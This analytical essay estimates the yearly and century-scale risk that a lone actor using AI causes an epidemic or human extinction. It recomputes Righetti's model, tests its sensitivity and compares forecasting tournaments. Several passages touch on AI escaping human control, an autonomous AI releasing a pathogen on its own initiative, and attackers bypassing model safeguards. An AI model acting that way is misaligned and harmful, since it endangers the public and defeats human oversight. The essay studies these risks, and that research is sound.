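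The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak support for his estimates because the reviewers had read his draft first. Some reviewers also gave ranges for the same term that did not overlap. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group that had not seen the model. Righetti reads that group's closest comparable answers as about 0.3% rising to 2%, although those figures may also include epidemics that start with laboratory accidents.

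People who quote Righetti's report may give different numbers for the same scenario. Its web page gives the increase as 0.1% to 0.6%, the same as the reviewers' medians, while its abstract gives his own estimates of 0.15% and 1.0%.

### Checking the sum by hand

The calculation is simple enough to check. For biologists, the number of attacks a year without AI is:

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0060

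The other groups work in the same way.

| Group | Attacks per year, baseline | Attacks per year, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 0.0020 | 0.0436 |
| Others | 0.0007 | 0.0132 |
| Total | 0.0087 | 0.0688 |
| Chance of an epidemic (total × 20%) | 0.17% | 1.4% |

The hand-calculated baseline is close to the simulated 0.15%, but the hand-calculated 1.4% is higher than the simulated 1.0%. Much of this gap comes from an inconsistency in the report. Operational success for the two less trained groups is 33% in the summary table but 26% in the main text's tables. With 26%, the hand calculation gives 0.16% and 1.1%.

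The summary table also labels this row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the model uses the figures as success rates. If the label were right, biologists would succeed only 33% of the time and everyone else 67%, although the text says biologists should find it easier to avoid suspicion. Taking the label literally would leave the baseline at about 0.17% but raise the AI scenario from 1.4% to 2.4%. The baseline barely changes because the lower success rate for biologists offsets the higher one for everyone else. In the AI scenario, biologists are a much smaller part of the total, so their lower rate offsets less of the increase.

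The remaining difference exists because the headline results are medians, which don't add or multiply like ordinary numbers. For instance, Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but his combined figure is 1%. Each group has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its median. The chance that at least one of the three is that dangerous is higher than the chance for any one group, and this raises the median of the total.

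The same thing happens with deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 a year, but the simulation gives about 2,000. His 2.5 million is close to the mean of a skewed distribution. A few enormous epidemics pull that mean above the median, which is about one million for the same range.

When the true rate is uncertain, the chance that something happens next year is the mean of the possible rates, and the mean of a right-skewed distribution is higher than its median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, his ranges imply a mean of about 0.4% a year at baseline and about 3% in the AI scenario. His headline figures may therefore understate the overall probability by a factor of two or three, even if all his inputs are right.

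### From an epidemic to extinction

Righetti's main range goes up to ten million deaths, about an eighth of one per cent of humanity. In one more scenario he considers, AI also helps attackers find something more dangerous, and the range extends to 100 million deaths, which would still leave almost 99% of people alive.

Extending his curve to eight billion deaths reveals little about the chance of extinction, because the result depends on the curve's shape far beyond any epidemic on record. A lognormal curve through the main range gives a chance of about one in 15 billion that an epidemic kills that many people. A similar curve through the range for the more dangerous scenario gives about one in 10,000, more than a million times higher. The curves also leave out islands, quarantine and everything else that determines whether the last people survive.

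The alternative is to add the conditional extinction probability as a separate term. No data support any particular value, so the values in this table are only illustrative. The calculation uses the rounded medians of 0.15% and 1% a year.

| Conditional extinction probability | Yearly risk, baseline | Yearly risk, AI scenario | Risk over a century, AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
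| 1 in a million | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |

The AI scenario makes every nonzero risk in the table about seven times higher. Raising the chance that such an epidemic would kill everyone from one in 10,000 to one in 100 makes the risk a hundred times higher. So someone who expects no help from AI but puts that chance at one in 100 should estimate a yearly risk about fifteen times as high as someone who accepts the whole AI scenario but puts the chance at one in 10,000.

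So two people can agree about everything AI does and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Better trials of AI assistance could not settle that disagreement.

The figures for a century assume a constant yearly risk, so they show how a risk accumulates and are not a forecast.

Leaving out the extreme end also lowers the expected number of deaths, Righetti's main concern. In the AI scenario, a conditional extinction probability of one in 10,000 would add about 8,000 expected deaths a year to his 14,000. At one in 100, it would add about 800,000, and nearly all the expected deaths would come from extinction, which the model does not include. He found a smaller effect in the historical data. The sources he relied on mostly put the average epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but removing epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers that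 to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

### Changing one term at a time

To see which of the other terms matter most, we can move each one to the bottom and then the top of its 90% range while leaving the rest at their central values. This table shows how each move changes the baseline estimate from the hand-calculated 0.17%.

| Term changed for all three groups | Yearly chance of an epidemic | High result divided by low |
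|---|---|---|
| People | 0.06% to 0.43% | 7 |
| Laboratory success | 0.03% to 0.49% | 14 |
| Operational success | 0.09% to 0.29% | 3 |
| Attempt rate | 0.02% to 2.0% | 100 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 0.09% to 0.35% | 4 |

The complete AI scenario raises the hand-calculated figure by a factor of eight. The uncertainty about how many people would try spans a factor of 100, the same as the gap between the two illustrative values for the conditional extinction probability, one in 10,000 and one in 100. Existing cases rule out very high attempt rates, but there are no cases to constrain the conditional extinction probability, which could lie well outside those two values.

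The record of attempts also suggests that the central rate for science graduates is about ten times too high. If we divide it by ten, and do the same for the less trained group so that graduates still have the higher rate, the baseline falls only from 0.17% to 0.13%, because biologists account for most of it. But the AI scenario falls from 1.4% to about 0.35%, so AI would multiply the risk by about three instead of eight. Most of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from graduates, so it depends on a rate that his own evidence doesn't support well.

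In the AI scenario, raising only the graduates' laboratory success would increase the hand-calculated risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. Adding the gains for biologists and the least trained group brings it to 0.81%. The rest of the rise, to 1.4%, comes from the assumption that people try more often once AI makes success more likely. The assumed doubling of attempts is a guess, and several reviewers considered a higher attempt rate too speculative.

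When Righetti varied the graduates' figures, ability and willingness reinforced each other. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million kept them below 33,000. Doing both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. AI could well change both, and a study that changes only one term at a time will miss their combined effect.

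#### How many attackers want everyone dead?

Not everyone who tries to cause an epidemic wants human extinction, so the attempt rate must also be multiplied by the share of attackers who do. If that share is one in ten, the illustrative risk of one in a million a year falls to one in ten million. If it is one in a hundred, the risk falls to one in 100 million.

The seven past cases in the database that Righetti used are too few to establish this share, and some involved organisations much larger than a lone actor.

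The conditional extinction probability also has to refer to the same group of attackers as the attempt rate. Otherwise we could easily discount for motive twice. Suppose that only one attacker in ten wants extinction, and that only those attackers could cause it. If one epidemic in 10,000 leads to extinction across all attackers, the chance for those who want it must be one in 1,000. Multiplying one in 10,000 by one in ten would repeat the discount, because the one in 10,000 already includes attackers who don't want extinction.

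#### What would safeguards change?

Righetti calculates the AI scenario without safeguards because he wants to know how much safeguards would be worth. Applying the formula for partial safeguards to the hand-calculated figures gives the following results.

| Share of AI's help that safeguards prevent | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.77% |
| 90% | 0.29% |
| 99% | 0.19% |
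| All | 0.17% |

Safeguards on AI can therefore reduce the risk by at most a factor of about eight. Most of that benefit comes from preventing the first 90% of AI's help. Measures such as checks by suppliers could bring the risk below 0.17%, because they also lower the chance of operational success for people who don't use AI.

The multiplier for extinction is the same if safeguards don't change the conditional extinction probability. If that probability is one in 10,000, a 90% effective safeguard would lower the yearly risk of extinction from about 1.4 in a million to 0.3 in a million.

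### When the terms depend on each other

Someone who has mastered difficult laboratory work is probably more patient and competent than most people, and so may be better at avoiding the police. Righetti estimates that about 20% of all novices would overcome the operational obstacles. For the few who would also succeed in the laboratory, he raises this to 50% in his text, which matches neither the 26% nor the 33% in his tables.

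His reviewers also found this hard. One said that the two kinds of success were too intertwined to estimate separately, and another noted that a good scientist may be bad at keeping secrets. The dispute has a limited effect on the estimate. Even if everyone who succeeded in the laboratory also succeeded operationally, the baseline would only double, from 0.17% to 0.34%, and the risk in the AI scenario would rise from 1.4% to 3.8%.

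A link between skill and the number of deaths could matter more. The model gives every group the same number of deaths and the same chance of causing an epidemic, but reviewers thought that chance should differ between groups. One reviewer expected biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an epidemic started by a biologist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, and one started by anyone else has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The yearly risk of extinction is then about 1.2 in a million at baseline and 2.5 in a million in the AI scenario. AI still makes an epidemic eight times as likely, but it only roughly doubles the risk of extinction, because most of the additional attackers are not biologists and their epidemics are less likely to kill everyone.

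This weakens any argument that infers a higher extinction risk directly from a larger number of capable people. This objection would no longer hold if AI gave novices the expertise to design something new, because the gap between the groups would shrink. A modest improvement in what the best-trained attackers can do could raise extinction risk more than a large increase in the number of beginners who can do what is already possible.

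Some uncertainties also apply to all attackers at once. Righetti gets his 20% chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that the kind of attack he considers could cause one at all, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses correctly, and an 80% chance that the outbreak spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. Unlike the other two factors, the first is shared by all attackers, because if this kind of attack can't cause an epidemic, it will fail however many people try it.

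Over one year this makes almost no difference, because more than one attack is unlikely. Over a century of the AI scenario, we would expect about seven attacks. If each had a separate 16% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 67%. If the 40% is instead the chance of something that is true for all the attacks or for none, the figure falls to about 37%. The century figures for extinction could be too high for the same reason.

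### What lies outside the model

Righetti says his result is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He leaves out states and larger groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on weapons. Those omissions suit a question about lone actors, but they would be a serious gap in an estimate of the total risk, since organisations can divide up the work and spend far more money.

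Righetti also leaves out every route that doesn't involve an epidemic. His profile at GovAI, the research organisation where he works, lists a separate paper on language models and bomb plots. Bombs matter a great deal for the risk of murder, but including them would hardly change the estimated risk of extinction. Including a route through a very powerful autonomous AI system could change it a lot, and that route would need its own chain of terms.

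In his scenario the AI gives advice, but a person still does the physical work and needs some skill. If automated laboratories did all of that work, the model's laboratory success rate could approach 100% for every group. If the other terms stayed as they are in the AI scenario, the hand calculation would then give about 1.7 attacks a year and an epidemic roughly every three years. Three-quarters of the attacks would come from the least trained group, for which the evidence on attempt rates is weakest.

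That is an extreme case, and the result is too high if most people would give up or if the companies running the machines refused suspicious work. It also uses attempt rates for people who have little hope of success, and those rates might well rise if success were easy. Even so, it shows that the 1% figure applies only to an AI that gives advice and is not an upper limit on how much AI could raise the risk.

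Cost is another limit that could change. The model counts only people who could afford the equipment, and one reviewer thought this cost limited how much AI could raise the risk. If cheaper services removed that limit, the first term would grow too, and all three groups would have to include people the model now leaves out.

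## What have forecasters said, and how far can such numbers be trusted?

Nobody has data on the last term of the chain, so some researchers ask people to judge the probability of a whole disaster instead. No published forecast covers a lone actor who uses AI to kill everyone. The closest ones cover engineered disease from any source, extinction caused by AI in any way, or AI-assisted epidemics that would leave nearly everyone alive.

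A forecast of a broader event still limits how likely a narrower one can be. Someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from engineered diseases by 2100 can't consistently give a higher chance of extinction from a lone actor's engineered disease by then. This limit doesn't cover other ways an individual could use AI to cause extinction, such as ordering a very powerful autonomous AI system to do it.

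### Experts against superforecasters

Toby Ord's estimate of a one in thirty risk from engineered pandemics is probably the best-known figure, though Thorstad found it unsupported. It includes accidents and state-engineered diseases as well as attacks by individuals.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether forecasters who disagree can persuade each other. Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The organisers feared that a written debate about extinction from disease might give someone ideas for causing it, so they asked about it only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports the medians for engineered pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

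| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than four for a catastrophe and by a factor of 100 for extinction. Dividing the third row by the second suggests that superforecasters see roughly a 1% chance that such a catastrophe goes on to kill practically everyone, and experts roughly a 33% chance. These are ratios of medians, so they may not match what any one person believes, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction, which has little to do with AI's effect on would-be attackers.

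Discussion did not settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. By the end, the superforecasters had cut their estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens to about a tenth of what it was, while the experts had slightly raised theirs. Only seven of the fourteen biological risk experts completed the final survey, so their median is a single person's answer. The organisers had also recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Replying to a reader, Williams agreed that these experts were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

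One question did separate non-state attackers from governments. Superforecasters expected 0.038 biological attacks by non-state attackers that would each kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, or about a 0.14% chance per year. The experts' median was zero. Oddly, the experts also gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, even though they expected no attack of that size by 2050, from states or anyone else. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of something the questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

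The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and superforecasters gave 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists their estimates for AI alone as about 3% and 0.4%, respectively. The AI figures are upper limits on the probability of the autonomous route, but they don't separate AI systems that act against everyone's wishes from systems that obey a murderous user. All these forecasts predate ChatGPT.

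### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues asked directly about AI, but considered a disaster much smaller than extinction. Its 46 experts gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both estimates include laboratory accidents and attacks by states.

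If the 0.3% median averages over futures with and without such an AI, it implies that the experts gave that AI at most a 20% chance, because 20% of the 1.5% median is already 0.3%. Most of them expected it after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached that level by April 2025.

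The risk could now be above or below 1.5%. The experts presumably took a high score on the test as a sign that AI would help people in practice. But in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices did far worse than forecasters expected, and those with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass the test and overestimated what novices would do with its help. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

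In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts complete a demanding virology task. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of genetic material to check customers and orders. A dangerous open-weight model would undermine the companies' protections.

In a follow-up published in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The respondents' estimates of biological risk then became much closer together. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, although the trial gave everyone a good reason to revise, people also tend to move towards a group's average once they have seen it.

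### The forecasts side by side

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie modelled the risk instead of polling people. The earlier extrapolation from past attacks comes from this paper. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their view as being that the probability of extinction from an engineered disease is "extremely low", but that it can't be ruled out.

Williams compares the tournament's estimates with several older ones, including those from a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom and a 2021 forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

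| Source | Event | Period | Probability | Distance from a lone actor causing extinction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | Century from 2020 | 1 in 30 | Any cause or actor; includes collapses with survivors |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction from disease | By 2100 | 2.05% | Any actor; not specific to AI |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left after an engineered disease | By 2100 | 1% | Any actor, including accidents; allows a few survivors |
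| Tournament superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 0.01% | The same |
| Metaculus | Disease kills over 95% of people | By 2100 | 0.17% | Could leave up to 400 million survivors |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from attacks, extrapolated from smaller ones | Each year | 1.4 in a million | Any attacker; no allowance for AI |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with a highly capable AI | Includes AI, but nearly everyone survives |

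Spread evenly over the years, Ord's estimate is about 1 in 3,000 a year, the tournament experts' is about 1 in 8,000, and the superforecasters' is about 1 in 800,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation gives about 1 in 700,000. This is close to the superforecasters' estimate, but the agreement doesn't do much to support either figure, because the superforecasters were considering the effects of future technology and the extrapolation leaves those effects out.

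The rows closest to extinction are not specific to AI, and the row that includes AI is about an epidemic 80,000 times smaller. Estimating the risk from a lone actor therefore means taking one of these numbers and guessing what share of it lone actors using AI would cause. If that share were a tenth, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 by 2100 using the superforecasters' figure, or 1 in 300 over a century using Ord's. The tenth is invented, but applying the same share to both figures always gives results that differ by a factor of more than 300.

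### What language models answer

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

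Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options.

| Cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| AI systems that escape human control | 88% |
| Competition that pushes people to use unsafe AI | 10% |
| Failures inside organisations | 1% |
| Malicious use | 0% |

The zero is rounded, so a few answers may have named malicious use. Each answer could name only one cause, so multiplying the zero by the 10% doesn't show that the models assign almost no risk to malice. If every model assigned 40% of the risk to loss of control and 30% to malicious use, all of them would choose loss of control and malicious use would score zero. The question also counted disempowerment, which a lone actor who wants everyone dead isn't seeking, and the option for malicious use included propaganda and surveillance by groups.

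The 241 models' answers would not be independent judgements even if the question were better, and Kauk doesn't treat them that way. The models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers probably fall in a narrow range more because the models had similar training than because anyone knows much about the risk.

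### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists in weapons proliferation. Their combined answers implied about a 50% chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world within five years. No attack on the scale they feared took place. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

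The result is modest evidence against the specialists, though one forecast can't show whether a whole field exaggerates. Suppose that beforehand we thought 50% and 5% equally likely to be the right probability. Five years without the predicted event would happen half the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second, so our confidence in the 50% figure should fall from one half to about one third.

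Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, bet on a similar prediction: that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties ideally included people who needed hospital treatment, according to Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and he worried about "individual weirdos" as well as terrorist groups.

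COVID-19 then caused more than a million casualties within the time limit. It counted in Rees's favor if the virus came from a laboratory, but he and Pinker had not agreed how to decide that. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this rule from a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, on which the forecast fell to 2%. Ridley checked the agencies in December 2024 and found that none had taken that position, which left Pinker on course to win.

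Both men thought at the time that a laboratory origin was more likely than not, and Pinker put it at 60%. Pinker (2024) wrote in *Betting men* that his winning would not resolve the scientific question. The bet therefore tested whether health agencies would commit themselves, and it is almost no evidence about how well either man judges biological risk. Even a confirmed laboratory accident would not have been evidence about malice. Rees was arguably right about the spread of ability, since Righetti's estimate of 89,000 capable people is well into the thousands. But no lone attacker caused the disaster he feared, so the number of capable people was a poor guide to how soon one would.

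The tournament offers a larger test, because 38 of its short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

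Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so we can't use it to choose between estimates of 1% and 0.01%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule is hard to beat on short-term questions, but it is useless for estimating the risk of human extinction because it would predict survival every year and be wrong only in the year extinction happened.

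### Learning from smaller attacks and from survival

Extrapolation at least starts from events that have happened, but it requires estimating how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths increase. Going from 1,000 deaths to eight billion takes almost seven tenfold increases, so a small error in that rate compounds into a large one. If attacks become three times rarer with each tenfold increase, about one in 2,000 of those that kill at least 1,000 people would kill everyone, compared with about one in 67,000 if they become five times rarer. There are too few large attacks on record to tell which rate is right.

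Humans have survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, which is evidence that the risk of extinction from them is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's caution about even this evidence, since early humans did not depend on fragile modern systems. Our survival is much weaker evidence that we are safe from lone actors with AI, who have existed for only a few years.

Our survival so far may also be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because only survivors can look back. This problem is called the anthropic shadow. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face a 1% risk of extinction over some period and 1,000 that each face a 90% risk. Afterwards, about 990 of the first group and 100 of the second still have inhabitants, all of whom see a past without extinction. If we knew that our planet was one of the 2,000, we could infer that it was probably in the safer group, since about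 91% of the surviving planets are. But we have only one planet, and philosophers disagree about whether the same reasoning works when the other planets are merely possible.

Counting failed attempts and smaller epidemics partly avoids this problem, but it can't show how often an attack that had taken hold would kill the last survivors.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

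P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

When the first part is tiny, the second can easily be larger. One curve fitted to Righetti's range of epidemic sizes gave a one in 15 billion chance that an epidemic would kill everyone, and a curve fitted to his more dangerous scenario gave one in 10,000. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the first curve is right and thinks there is a 1% chance that the second is. Their answer should be about one in a million, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the first curve is wrong. That is 15,000 times the first curve's result.

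A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption for a calculation in this field. Righetti's report is careful, yet it contains a summary rate forty times too high, and two teams using the same model of laboratory accidents got answers more than ten million times apart. So a calculation that puts the risk from a lone actor at one in a trillion is not credible, even if readers can't find a mistake in it.

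The argument does not justify a high estimate either. It requires a probability of disaster if the calculation is flawed, which is also a judgement. If someone puts that probability at one in a million, the total stays very small. Errors can also make an estimate too high. A calculated risk of one in thirty can be too low by a factor of thirty at most, but it can be too high by a much larger factor.

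### Fifty years of warnings

*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) argues against taking such forecasts seriously. It criticises a recurring argument that an attack using a new technology is likely because some people want mass destruction, biology offers a way to achieve it, and the technology makes the work cheaper, easier to do and easier to hide. Bioethicists have made this argument about one technology after another, including genetic engineering in the 1970s and later synthetic biology, often with the same few examples. A later version replaces the human attacker with a superintelligent AI.

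The article argues that the weak step is inferring that an attack is likely because AI makes it easier. It identifies only one verified set of biological attacks meant to cause mass casualties, by Aum Shinrikyo in 1993, and they failed so completely that the authorities learned of them only two years later. An attacker working alone in a garage would have to design, produce and spread a pathogen without falling ill or arousing suspicion. AI could reduce some of these difficulties, but an argument based only on their getting smaller would have been just as convincing in 1975.

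It also argues that governments would respond to an attack that killed a million people with far more surveillance and regulation than followed the attacks of September 2001, and that this would make a second attack much harder. Extinction would therefore require someone to gain the means of killing everyone before anyone had successfully used lesser means.

That is a good reason to doubt models in which attacks continue at a constant rate. It is less convincing for an attacker who wants to kill everyone, because such a person has a reason to wait for a weapon that could do it and might give no warning. Governments also couldn't recall an open-weight model after an attack. COVID-19 is a weak test of the prediction. Many people, including Rees and Pinker, came to think it probably started in a laboratory, and no crackdown on that scale followed. But governments never agreed on its origin,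 and they would surely react more strongly to an obvious attack.

The usual reply to the complaint about false alarms is that a rare event should be absent from a short record. At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, the chance of going fifty years without a deliberate epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people was about 93%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 61%. Fifty years without such an epidemic count against estimates above about 6% a year, but not against an estimate of 0.1% a year. Some of the people who called an attack imminent must have meant a risk about as high as 6%.

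The reply explains why fifty quiet years don't count against low estimates, but it doesn't show that those estimates are right, since we would also expect fifty quiet years if the risk were zero. Astral Codex Ten points out that surviving to 2100 would also tell us almost nothing about whose forecast was better. Someone who now finds the tournament's 1% and 0.01% forecasts for engineered disease equally credible should, if still alive in 2100, have lowered their confidence in the 1% forecast only from 50% to 49.75%.
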